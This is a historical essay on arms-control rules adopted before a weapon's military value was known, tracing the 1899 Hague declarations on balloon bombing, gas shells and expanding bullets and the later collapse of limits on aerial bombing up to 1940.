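# Weapons rules written before the weapon's military value was known, and whether they last

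## What does it mean to make a rule before a weapon's worth is known?

In the law of war, an early rule is a legal limit on a weapon that states agree to before the weapon is widely used in battle. Scholars call this practice *ex ante* regulation, though some use the term more narrowly. Neil Renic, a peace researcher, applies it only to rules made before a weapon has been used in battle at all, and has a separate name for rules on a weapon that is in use but still uncommon.

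The best-known early rules are three short declarations on new weapons, dated 29 July 1899. They came out of a conference of 26 states at The Hague, called by the Russian Tsar. *Declaration (IV,1)* banned bombing from balloons or by similar new methods, but only for five years. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread poison gas. *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body.

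The same conference produced all three bans, but they fared very differently. The balloon ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty record. The gas ban failed to keep gas out of the war, as German forces released chlorine at the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call the attack technically allowable because the chlorine came from canisters and the declaration covered only projectiles. The ban on expanding bullets is still law, and Montenegro became bound by it as recently as 2007, according to the Dutch government. Coupland and Loye, in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2003), knew of allegations that armies had broken it but of no proven case.

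One possible explanation is that bombing and gas turned out to be useful in war and expanding bullets did not. This is true in some senses of "useful" and false in others.

### Military utility

Military utility is how much a weapon helps a force reach its aims, compared with the force's other means. In *Military utility*, a proposal for defence planners, Andersson, Bang and colleagues (2015) tie the concept to a particular military actor in a particular context. In their account, it depends on how effective the weapon is, how well it suits the rest of the force, and whether the force can afford it. A weapon can therefore work perfectly on a test range and still have little military utility if the army cannot supply it or already owns something cheaper that does the job.

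Governments can act only on how useful they believe a weapon to be, which is its perceived utility, and that belief can change. *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), an early study of attempts to regulate war from the air, gives the example of the explosive bullet. European states renounced small explosive bullets at St Petersburg in 1868, when no army was using them in war. Airmen in the First World War then found them very useful, and the rules of air warfare that a commission of jurists drafted in 1923 allowed them. The basic idea of the bullet had not changed, but aircraft had given it a new use. The drafters of a rule can therefore believe something different about a weapon's worth from the armies that later have to keep the rule, and the two beliefs are likely to differ when the rule is made early.

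A weapon's worth also depends on its substitutes, meaning permitted weapons or methods that do nearly the same job. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, distinguishes weapons that are effective from weapons that are *uniquely* effective. A laser that destroys eyesight can put enemy soldiers out of action, but a dazzler, which blinds them temporarily, can often do the same. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq. An army that gives up permanently blinding lasers loses only the difference in usefulness between the two, which may be small even if the banned laser works very well.

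A weapon may also be worth a great deal to one side and very little to the other. In October 1805 the American inventor Robert Fulton blew up a brig in front of William Pitt, the British prime minister, to show what a submarine bomb could do. Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy, who retells the story in his introduction to Royse's book, quotes Earl St Vincent, an admiral, as saying that Pitt was a fool to back a kind of warfare that "they who commanded the seas did not want". St Vincent feared that the device would succeed and that Britain, with the strongest fleet, would lose by it. A state in that position may want a ban *because* the weapon works, so its support for a ban does not show that it thought little of the weapon.

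### Three measures of durability

A rule can last in three ways, and it can manage one without the others:

- its text stays in force;
- states stay bound by it, neither leaving nor declining to renew;
- armies keep to it in war.

The balloon ban shows why a treaty's remaining in force is a poor measure of its success. In 1907 a second Hague conference renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, according to the UK government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907). The third conference never met, so the renewed ban is technically still in force, as Watts (2015) points out in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. But France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the 1899 ban, did not ratify the new one, and it did not restrict bombing in any significant way.

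Scholars measure the success of arms control differently. Scharre and Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), say it succeeds when states hold back in developing, building, deploying or using a weapon. An agreement's legal status seems to them to have little or no bearing on whether states do so. Crootof, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), calls a ban successful only if states both enact it and use the weapon less because of it.

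Compliance with a rule can also mislead. States have kept weapons off the moon, but Scharre and Lamberth observe that such bans have held only where placing weapons had low military value to begin with. If no party has ever thought that breaking a rule would bring a large gain, the rule is untested, and its record doesn't show whether it is strong or weak.

### The minimum of law

A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law binds all states, whatever they have signed. Customary law grows out of what states do, and Lamberth and Scharre quote the standard formula for it, "general practice accepted as law". A treaty rule can become custom over time, as Coupland and Loye think the ban on expanding bullets has.

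The change matters because the Hague declarations were narrow as treaties. Those on balloons and bullets bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and they contained what lawyers call a general participation clause. If two parties were at war and a state that had never joined the declaration, however small, entered on one side, the declaration stopped binding anyone in that war, including the two original enemies in their dealings with each other.

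Reciprocity depends on what the enemy does, not on whether it has joined a treaty. A state keeps the rule because its enemy does, and for as long as its enemy does. Governments sometimes state this condition formally. Before they ratified the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another state broke it. More often, states reciprocate without any such declaration. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat slower to follow an enemy in breaking a treaty, but it was rare for only one side to show restraint.

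The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, or CCW, has protocols that each limit a particular kind of weapon, including one that bans blinding lasers. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single government that values a weapon can block a protocol on it. This makes the historical evidence selective. If the weapons in CCW protocols look like weapons that no major army much wanted, part of the reason is that rules on the others could not be adopted.

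### The utility claim and its versions

Royse's classic statement of the claim is that a weapon "will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less ...". He reasoned that a government can limit all the competing interests within its country, but no authority stands above states at war, so a rule succeeds only where it fits what armies already want. He thought the record supported this. The Hague conferences condemned expanding bullets and bombs dropped from free balloons, which he considered inefficient or useless, but left the high-explosive shell, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes lawful. In his foreword he went further and denied that any power in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage.

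Royse himself wrote that the conferences proved no absolute formula, and one of his examples is disputable, since the British army of 1899 did not regard expanding bullets as inefficient. Most of his evidence also concerns which rules states adopt. His explosive bullet is the more relevant case for whether a rule survives, because the rule was made before the bullet became useful.

The two lists that followed in 2015 are both by American law professors. In both, effectiveness remains a main factor, alongside several others. Watts names six traits that make a weapon tolerant of regulation or resistant to it, and Crootof names eight that make a ban more likely to succeed.

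| What bears on a rule's chances | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the weapon | Perhaps the most important trait; effective weapons resist rules | Most failed bans concerned very effective weapons |
| Other means to the same end | No separate trait | Helps a ban; most failed bans concerned weapons unique at the time |
| Novelty | Mixed record | Not among the eight |
| Wide deployment | Makes a ban harder, though not impossible | Not among the eight |
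| Kind of wound | Wounds that doctors cannot readily treat favour a rule | Claims of needless suffering help little by themselves |
| Indiscriminate effects | A legal principle, outside the six traits | Helps, but does not ensure a ban |
| Threat to the existing military or social order | Strong sign of resistance | Not among the eight |
| Public revulsion and campaigning | Favours a rule | Favours a ban, but far from decisive |
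| Clear and narrow wording | Not among the six | Favours a ban |
| An earlier rule on a similar weapon | Not among the six | Favours a ban, unless new technology raises the weapon's utility |
| Commitment of the states that matter | Not among the six | The best single indicator |

Watts distinguishes two kinds of effectiveness. Some weapons give access to an enemy who was previously out of reach, as aircraft and submarines did. Others can decide a war, and nuclear weapons are his main example. He acknowledges that politics, culture and religion may outweigh anything about the weapon itself, and that states that refuse to ban a weapon may still accept limits on its use. His entry on novelty bears directly on early rules but gives no clear answer. States accepted early limits on aerial bombing and gas but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons.

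Crootof does not try to weigh her eight factors against each other, and the last, states' commitment to a ban, explains less than it seems to. If states commit because they think the weapon is worth little, its low utility is the underlying cause. But she rejects the claim that effective weapons can never be banned, citing chemical weapons as an exception and anti-personnel mines as a possible second one.

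Scharre and Lamberth rearrange these factors into two questions, whether states want the limit and whether they can make it work. The first depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible states think it is, and value generally weighs most. The second depends on whether the line is clear, whether armies are able to comply, whether each side can check on the other, and how many states have to agree. Royse did not have this second explanation of failure, that a rule may collapse because armies could not keep it in practice even if they wanted to. Scharre and Lamberth also recognize that value, horror and practicality can all change after the signing.

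### What would count against the claim

The claim about survival is that a weapons rule lasts only while the weapon seems of little use. Evidence against it would be a government or army that kept to the rule even though it had the weapon, had no good substitute, and stated on the record at the time that the weapon would bring a large gain. A rule that fails while the weapon still looks worthless is a weaker objection, because it is consistent with the claim and shows only that something else, such as an expiry clause or a loophole, can also end a rule. Rules that were never tested are not evidence either way.

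Retaliation makes the cases harder to interpret. An army may think gas very useful but hold back because the enemy has it too. It seems better to define utility as what the weapon does for the force that uses it, and to treat fear of the enemy's reply as a separate reason for holding back. If utility also took retaliation into account, gas could be called not useful on balance, and almost no restraint could ever count against the claim. Under the narrower definition, an army deterred from using a weapon it values is evidence against the claim, though not evidence that law or conscience caused the restraint.

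The argument can also become circular, as the debate over chemical weapons shows. Watts thinks they never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, and treats the ban on them as support for the utility claim. Crootof sees the ban as an exception because she thinks the weapons have proved useful in many situations. Scharre and Lamberth agree that they are useful, since the mere threat of gas forces troops to wear masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. If the only evidence that a weapon had little value is that armies did not use it, no case can count against the utility claim. Evidence of what armies believed has to come from what governments wrote, bought and trained for while the rule was still in doubt.

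## What did the delegates of 1899 think the new weapons were worth?

The Hague conference began partly as an attempt to save money. Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, traces it to the summer of 1898, when Russian ministers were trying to avoid replacing their outdated artillery with an expensive new model. In the programme it sent out, Russia asked governments to stop adopting new firearms, explosives and powders, and to ban bombing from balloons.

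Most of the Russian proposals failed. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), written by a member of the American delegation, records the votes. No state voted for a freeze on field guns, and Russia itself abstained. The delegates refused, by twelve votes to nine, to give up new high explosives. The vote on automatic rifles is the most useful here because no army had adopted such a rifle yet. Nine states voted for a ban, six voted against and six abstained, and Russia was the only great power in favour. So the great powers would give up an untried weapon only if they expected little from it, or at least had no firm hopes of it.

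In June, Captain William Crozier, the American army's delegate, told his colleagues that where they had imposed no limit, it was "the 'efficacy' that we have wished to safeguard", even at the risk of more suffering. Royse quotes the speech in *Aerial Bombardment*.

### Balloons

Military balloons in 1899 drifted with the wind. Royse found only a handful of earlier attempts to bomb from balloons, and all of them failed. When the Austrians tried it against Venice in 1849, the wind blew their balloons back over the Austrian lines.

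Steerable aircraft were close, though. Count Zeppelin had started building his first metal airship. In the United States, Samuel Langley had flown a steam-driven model aeroplane for more than half a mile, and the government had given him $50,000 towards one that could carry a man. Some of the military delegates knew about this kind of work. When Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, said that the aerial bomb did not yet exist, Colonel Gilinsky of Russia answered that England and several other countries were studying it.

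Some delegates wanted to ban attacks from balloons because they thought such attacks would work. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands imagined balloons dropping poisonous or sleep-inducing gas into the middle of an army and disabling it at once. He considered this close to treachery because troops could not guard against it. The sub-commission on military questions voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

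A week later Crozier moved to limit the ban to five years. In a speech that Hull translates, he argued that existing balloons could not be steered and carried very little, and that their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But a perfected balloon might reach the critical point of a battlefield at the critical moment and decide the battle, which would confine the destruction to where it mattered and shorten the war. The delegates had no experience of such a weapon, he said, so to ban it permanently would be to act "entirely in the dark". A later conference could extend the ban if the balloon's bad qualities persisted.

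Crozier argued that the balloon was both useless and inhumane because it was inaccurate, and that better steering would fix both problems. He assumed that airmen who were able to hit an artillery battery would choose to aim at one.

The French and British delegates supported him. General Mounier of France said better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war". Gilinsky held out for a ten-year ban but failed, and the full commission then unanimously accepted a five-year one.

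Later commentators disagree about what Crozier wanted. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, cites two of them. A. Pearce Higgins, a British international lawyer, wrote that Crozier tried strenuously to make the ban permanent. Royse called the American delegation perhaps the most active in opposing a permanent ban. The official minutes, which Hull worked from, mostly support Royse. Crozier did vote for the permanent ban at first, and that vote entitled him to ask for the question to be reopened. He then argued for a five-year limit in the sub-commission and again in the full commission. Higgins may have had the first vote in mind, but his account is hard to reconcile with the speeches. Seth Low, another American delegate, wrote that October that his delegation was glad to join the declaration,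 "limited as it is to five years".

Royse suspects that the aeroplane experiments in America prompted Crozier's motion, although nobody mentioned them in the debates. He also suspects that the failure of a Russian-built airship before its first flight influenced Russia's position, since a permanent ban would have stopped other countries from using a weapon that Russia seemed unable to build. Both suspicions rest mainly on timing. If they are right, some governments expected more from aircraft than their delegates' speeches suggest.

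### Gas shells

Captain Scheine, the Russian naval delegate, proposed a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas as a fallback after his proposed ban on new explosives failed. Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary objected that all explosives give off gas that is more or less harmful. Scheine replied that he meant only shells built to spread such gas, not those that released it incidentally when they burst. The phrase "sole object" in the final text comes from this exchange. It kept ordinary high-explosive shells outside the ban, but it also left room for shells that had another purpose besides spreading gas.

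The ban's supporters compared gas to poisoned drinking water. They said that suffocation was a crueller death than being shot, and that gas fired into a besieged city would kill more civilians than ordinary shells. In Hull's summary of the speeches, nobody argues that gas shells would be useless. Most of the states that gave up gas seem to have had no settled belief about its military value.

Mahan thought this was a reason to vote no. He had three objections, which he insisted on having in the minutes:

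- No such shell was in use or had been through proper trials, so nobody could tell whether it would be decisive, or whether it would injure men more than was necessary to disable them.
- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and navies and armies now used both without scruple.
- It was illogical to be tender about gas when everyone accepted that a torpedo could sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred men.

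Only the first objection depended on not knowing what the shell could do. Mahan could have kept the third even after full trials, and Ambassador Andrew White, the head of his delegation, disputed it. White wrote in his diary that torpedoes struck only military forces, whereas gas bombs might kill great numbers of people in a town. He still gave way, because he was a layman facing leading military and naval experts. Mahan's position also suited the instructions from Washington. The secretary of state had doubted that it was wise to restrain American inventors, or that such an agreement would hold under the temptations of war.

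Six of the states in favour had made their votes conditional on unanimity, so the commission's president appealed to Mahan to change his vote. Mahan refused, saying it was a question of principle. Britain then also voted no, because the vote was not unanimous.

Crozier and Mahan both argued from the premise that nobody knew what the new weapons could do, but Crozier supported the ban on balloons and Mahan opposed the one on gas. One difference is that the balloon ban had a time limit, while in Hull's account of the gas debate nobody proposes one.

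### Expanding bullets

The British said they already knew how well different bullets worked in war. Their new Lee-Metford rifle fired a narrow bullet fully covered by a hard metal jacket, and soldiers complained that it did not stop a charging man. Major-General Sir John Ardagh, the British military delegate, made their case to the commission on 22 June in a statement that Holls prints in full. Ardagh said that in one small war in India, a man shot through with five of these bullets had walked a considerable distance to the English hospital to have his wounds dressed. He added that most of the wounded Dervishes who escaped after the battle of Omdurman in 1898 had been hit by the small British bullets, while the older, wider bullets of the Egyptian troops had put men out of the fight.

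The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, therefore made a bullet whose jacket left a little of the lead core exposed at the tip, so that it spread on impact. A written British declaration added evidence from the Chitral campaign of 1895, where the earlier jacketed bullet had pierced bone without breaking it. It also described official trials of two replacements, after which the government chose the one that caused less severe wounds.

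This evidence came from an interested party, and much of it was anecdote. The critics had even weaker evidence. They relied on experiments at Tübingen with a bullet whose bare lead tip was much longer than the Dum Dum's, and Ardagh denied that the two bullets were alike. Crozier complained that the delegates were condemning a bullet without having seen any facts about it.

The Dutch also fought colonial wars but valued the bullet differently. At a private meeting on 8 July, Jonkheer van Karnebeek of the Netherlands told the British delegates that a bullet lost penetration as it gained stopping power. Dutch troops were content with the fully jacketed bullet because it reached enemies sheltering behind jungle and stockades.

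Van Karnebeek also argued on legal grounds that the ban would apply only between its parties, so Britain could go on using expanding bullets in colonial wars. Lord Pauncefote, the senior British delegate, said he still could not accept the text, because it condemned bullets that British experts thought caused no unnecessary suffering. His answer suggests that Britain also wanted to avoid public condemnation of a bullet it had chosen, and perhaps to keep that bullet available for other wars.

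Crozier had a different reason for siding with Britain. The United States was satisfied with its jacketed bullet, but he expected rifle calibres to shrink further, and armies might then want a bullet that expanded in a regular way. He also thought it a mistake to ban a detail of construction, because designers could get round the ban, for example with a bullet that tumbled in the body, and the result might be crueller than the Dum Dum. He proposed to ban any bullet that caused worse wounds than were needed to put a man out of action. The conference never voted on his wording. The commission had already approved the original text by twenty votes to two, with Portugal abstaining.

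### What the states signed

The three texts are short, and much of their wording is the same.

| | Balloons | Gas | Expanding bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties gave up | launching "projectiles and explosives from balloons", or doing so by "other new methods of a similar nature" | projectiles whose "sole object" is "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" | "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body" |
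| Time limit | Five years | None | None |
| Outside the rule at first | Britain | Britain, United States | Britain, Portugal, United States |
| Joined in 1907 | Nobody, as it had expired | Britain | Britain, Portugal |

The bullet declaration also gave examples. The UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) quotes them as bullets with a hard envelope that "does not entirely cover the core" or that "is pierced with incisions". The first describes the Dum Dum.

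All three declarations had a general participation clause, under which they stopped binding the parties to a war when a belligerent, in the words of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, "shall be joined by a non-Contracting Power". The United States never joined the gas or bullet declarations, so its entry into a war between parties would release every army in that war from both.

Ratification went fairly smoothly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows fifteen states ratifying the gas ban on 4 September 1900. Turkey, the last of the signatories it lists, followed in June 1907. Britain joined on 30 August 1907, and Sir Edward Fry, its first delegate at the second Hague conference, explained that his government wanted as much unanimity as possible. The database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use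 of bullets* shows that Britain accepted the bullet ban on the same day, one day after Portugal, so both governments had changed their position within eight years.

The text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* gives no starting date for the five years. Hull counted them from the signing in July 1899, while the Dutch government counts them from September 1900, when the declaration came into force.

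### How ignorance affects agreement

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people agree on rules more easily when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them. They called this condition the veil of uncertainty. A card player who has already seen his hand will want rules that favour it, but before the deal he will want rules that make a good game for anyone. The longer a rule will last, the less each person can foresee about his own position, and the easier it should be to agree. Oran Young, a political scientist, applied the idea to international agreements in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989).

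The votes of 1899 fit fairly well with the idea that governments accept a ban more readily when they don't know who would gain from the weapon. Few governments could say who would gain from bombing or gas, and most signed the bans on them. Britain already had expanding bullets and refused to give them up. Most of the states that voted against Britain had no such bullets.

But the argument holds only if the parties agree that the weapon would leave them worse off on average. Crozier and Mahan did not accept this. Crozier thought a good bombing balloon might make wars shorter, and Mahan thought gas might prove more merciful than shells. A government that doubts whether a weapon is harmful on balance has little reason to ban it, even if it is unsure who will get it first.

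Ignorance also gives states a reason to wait. A state that will know more in a few years can gain by keeping its choice open until then. Economists call this gain option value. Mahan's position was in effect that the delegates should vote only after someone had produced the shell.

A time limit lets a state sign an agreement and keep most of its freedom to change course later. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos modeled this in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains between them, so they sign for a limited period, see how it works, and renegotiate. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a time limit. A limit is less useful if outside events make it hard to tell what effect the agreement has had. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose parties first agreed to it for 25 years and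 made it permanent in 1995.

The balloon ban fits Koremenos's model in that Crozier asked for a short term because the delegates knew so little. It fits less well because in her model states learn from living under the agreement, and they could not learn the military value of bombing by obeying a ban on it. That knowledge had to come from engineers, or from wars in which the ban did not apply.

Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning favours rules that last a long time, while Koremenos's favours short terms, but both can be right. A long term helps when no government can guess its future position. Once some governments think they can, they may agree only to a short term.

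Any party could leave the balloon or gas declaration on a year's notice, but a government that did so had to announce that it wanted to use the weapon. Crozier's time limit removed the need for that announcement, because a government could do nothing and let the ban expire.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two states are considering a ban on an untried weapon that has a 0.3 chance of proving useful. If it proves useful and both states arm, each loses 4. If it proves useless, nothing changes. Without a ban, each state's expected payoff is 0.3 × −4 = −1.2. If both keep the ban, each gets 0, so both sign.

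Now suppose one state expects to be well ahead, and to gain 3 if the weapon works. Without a rule, its expected gain is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. It would lose that gain under a permanent ban, so it refuses.

The state that expects to lead gives up nothing by signing a five-year ban if nobody can have the weapon ready within five years. It still expects +0.9 after the ban ends, so a little diplomatic credit is enough to persuade it to sign. Royse thought the 1899 ban met this condition, because no likely progress in aeronautics could have altered the military balance before it ran out.

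The expiry clause is worth most to a state that doesn't know where it will stand. Suppose such a state is equally likely to lead its rival or be level with it if the weapon works. With no rule, its expected payoff is half of +0.9 plus half of −1.2, or −0.15, so it would accept a permanent ban. It would prefer a five-year ban, which it could let lapse if it were ahead and renew if the two were level. The five-year ban is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 = +0.45.

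| What the state expects if the weapon works | No rule | Permanent ban | Five-year ban, then a new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be level with its rival | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| To lead | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| An even chance of either | −0.15 | 0 | +0.45 |

The rival can also choose whether to renew the ban after five years, and the table leaves out the chance that the rival is ahead. If it is, it will let the ban lapse, and the weaker state will have gained nothing from the first five years. If either state is ahead, the ban survives only when the weapon turns out to be useless, which happens in seven cases out of ten, and the ban then protects nobody. Two equally matched states would renew even a ban on a useful weapon, since each would otherwise lose 4.

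The length of the ban matters too. If the weapon were ready after eight years, the leading state would still lose nothing under a five-year ban, but it would lose two years of its advantage under the ten-year ban that Gilinsky wanted.

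## Why did the limits on bombing from the air give way?

The first ban on bombing from the air was never tested in its five years. Russia and Japan were both parties to it, and neither bombed the other from the air in their war of 1904 and 1905, but they had only balloons. According to *Aerial Bombardment*, some Russian balloon detachments needed 76 wagons and rarely reached a battle in time, while the Japanese balloons at Port Arthur stayed about five miles away. A balloon that drifted over enemy lines would almost certainly have been captured, so neither army gave up anything by obeying the ban.

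When the second conference met at The Hague in June 1907, several countries had steerable airships. French trials in 1905 had shown that a crew could bomb from one. The French airship *Patrie* could carry about 1,000 pounds of bombs and a crew of three, with a radius of action of 140 miles. Nobody had yet bombed from an airship in war, so governments still had to forecast its military value, but they could now base the forecast on trials. *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, a law article written some twenty years after the first conference, attributes the reversal in many governments' attitude to this progress and describes renewing the old ban as "out of the question".

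### The vote of 1907

Belgium proposed another five-year ban. Sir Edward Fry of Britain proposed that the ban last until the end of a third conference instead, and the delegates adopted his wording. The great powers split largely according to their air strength.

| State | Air strength in 1907, in Royse's account | What it did about renewal |
|---|---|---|
| France | The leading air power | Voted against |
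| Germany | Growing fast, still behind France | Voted for on condition of unanimity, then against |
| Russia | Third | Voted against |
| Italy | Fourth | Voted for in committee, never signed |
| Japan | Almost none | Voted for in committee, then abstained |
| Austria-Hungary | Weak, with stronger neighbours | Voted for |
| Britain | Weak, with London in reach of foreign airships | Asked for a longer ban and ratified it |
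| United States | Weak, but far from any air power | Voted for and ratified |

Britain had refused to sign in 1899 and now wanted a longer ban than anyone else. Lord Reay, one of its delegates, asked whether two elements were not enough for nations to fight in, and warned that air fleets would add to military budgets. Royse and several of the writers he cites suspect another motive, that the Royal Navy could not stop an airship over London. If they are right, Britain wanted the ban because the weapon might work, which was also Earl St Vincent's concern.

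Russia had moved in the opposite direction. In 1899 it had wanted a permanent ban, arguing that armies already had enough means of destruction. In 1907 its delegate Tcharykow argued that bombs from the air would hardly be more formidable than modern artillery, and that the same rules should govern both. Japan's delegate saw no advantage in a pledge to some powers while others, by not making it, forced Japan to go on studying the weapon.

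Air strength explains the great powers' votes well. Only 27 of the 44 states at the conference signed the new declaration, and none of the four leading air powers did. Air strength does not explain every vote, since Argentina, Montenegro and Persia opposed renewal though they had no air fleets to protect.

### "By whatever means"

In place of the ban, the air powers offered a rule about targets. Article 25 of the conference's rules on land war already prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, villages and buildings. France proposed adding "by whatever means" so that the article would plainly cover aircraft, and everyone agreed. Colonel Borel of Switzerland had objected to similar Italian and Russian proposals because he thought the old article already covered bombs from balloons. On that reading, the small states were getting nothing new in return for the ban.

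The article also fitted aircraft badly. An army has no need to shell an undefended town because it can walk in. An airship crew cannot occupy a town, and the factory or railway station it wants to destroy may be a hundred miles from the nearest soldier. If the town had a garrison or a few guns, a government could call it defended and bomb it. The rules of 1907 did not prohibit indiscriminate bombardment of civilians in a defended place. The Peace Palace Library's *Air warfare and international law bibliographic overview* describes this gap as much more serious once aircraft arrived.

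The first test came in Libya, which Italy invaded in 1911. That November an Italian airman dropped small bombs near Tripoli, the first bombing attack from an aeroplane. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* (1912), an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, discusses a later newspaper report that a bomb from an Italian airship had killed four non-combatants and wounded ten in the town of Zanzour. Italy had not signed the 1907 declaration, so it bound neither side. The editorial argues that Article 25 did bind them, because both had signed the land-war convention. But *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* (Garner, 1924) points out that neither had ratified it. Lawyers could still argue that the article restated customary law, though Garner had doubts about that too.

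The same weakness showed up again in the First World War. Under its general participation clause, the balloon declaration applied only if every country at war had joined it. Several had not, so it did not bind those that had, including Britain.

### What the first city raids taught

Early in the war a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to make 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that these raids killed about 1,400 people, compared with some 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war. They judge the raids largely ineffective militarily, because the crews could rarely hit their targets.

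Air staffs nevertheless came out of the war with a higher opinion of bombing, because they valued the fear it caused more than the damage. French official instructions of March 1918, which General Pershing had his staff translate for American airmen, described the moral effect and tactical results of bombing as "almost always more important than the actual damage done". Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, believed that the moral effect of bombing was twenty times the material effect. Scharre and Lamberth can find no evidence for his figure. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet went furthest, predicting that people under air attack would rise up and force their governments to end the war.

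Governments came to believe, on thin evidence, that bombing had much more military value than they had thought. The belief also made them fear bombing, and for the next twenty years they tried to restrict it while building more bombers.

### The Hague Rules of 1923

At the Washington conference on naval arms in 1921 and 1922, a sub-committee looked for a way to limit air forces and gave up. Its members decided that any country with airliners, aircraft factories and trained pilots had what it needed to form a bomber force, and nobody was willing to limit civil aviation. The United States and Japan were ready to discuss rules on how to use military aircraft, but Britain, France and Italy were not, so the conference referred the question to a commission of jurists from those five countries and the Netherlands.

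The jurists sat at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923, with military advisers beside them. The Dutch and Japanese delegations wanted to prohibit all bombing of towns away from the land battle. The Americans would have allowed it wherever the target was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. The compromise appears in the second part of the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which lawyers usually call the Hague Rules of Air Warfare:

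- Article 22 forbade bombing for the purpose of terrorizing civilians, injuring non-combatants or destroying private property of no military character.
- Article 24 dropped the old test of whether a town was defended. Crews could bomb only a military objective, meaning something whose destruction would bring an "obvious military advantage". The article listed the kinds: military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use.
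- Away from the land battle, a crew had to leave even a listed target alone if they could not bomb it without bombing civilians indiscriminately.
- Near the land battle, a crew could bomb a town if the troops or stores there seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians.
- A state whose forces broke Article 24 had to pay compensation.

No government ever adopted these rules. When a member of parliament asked about them in 1930, the British air ministry's spokesman replied that it had not been possible to get all the powers to agree (Hansard, 1930). He did not explain why they disagreed, but Royse suggests that the rules restricted a highly effective weapon more than governments would accept.

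His best evidence is what air forces were teaching at the time. In 1926 the American Air Service Tactical School advised its students that bombers could weaken an enemy people's morale "by attacks on centers of population". In the same text, the school acknowledged that the laws of war prohibited bombing political centres, and then described those centres as likely targets for reprisals. Britain had its own reason for wanting the freedom to bomb. Two months before the jurists met, it had put the Royal Air Force in charge of keeping order in Iraq, where bombing villages was cheaper than sending troops.

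### The disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934

The League of Nations opened a World Disarmament Conference at Geneva in February 1932. That June, US President Hoover proposed to abolish all bombing aircraft. The objection, as at Washington ten years earlier, was that a country could defeat the ban by turning its airliners into bombers. A British draft of March 1933 would have prohibited all bombing except for police purposes in certain outlying regions. This would have banned the kind of bombing Britain feared while letting it continue the kind it found useful. Germany walked out of the conference that October, and the talks ended without a treaty.

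In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Many people concluded that nations should ban the bomber. But if no defence could work, a state's only protection against another that cheated was its own bomber force, so the more a government believed Baldwin, the riskier it seemed to give up its bombers.

### How restraint ended, 1939 to 1940

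When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies also refrained. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Scharre and Lamberth trace what happened next:

1. Germany bombed Warsaw within weeks. It argued that the city had defences, so the rule of 1907 did not protect it. Poland could do little in return, and made only one air attack on German soil.
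2. Germany and Britain were more careful with each other. Hitler forbade air attacks on the British fleet unless the British attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but not targets on land.
3. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,000 people. Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories in Germany, and its crews were so inaccurate that in practice they were bombing the towns around them.
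4. That summer Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, ordered his crews to attack industry and airfields in Britain and to avoid unnecessary loss of civilian life. Hitler kept for himself the decision to order terror attacks as a reprisal.
5. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return. Hitler promised in a speech to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz on London followed.

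Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and anger ended the restraint, and that neither government had decided that all-out bombing would be to its advantage. They also blame the limit itself, because "military targets only" is a matter of degree and a government under attack cannot tell a navigation error from a change of policy. A total ban is easier to follow, and violations are easier to recognize.

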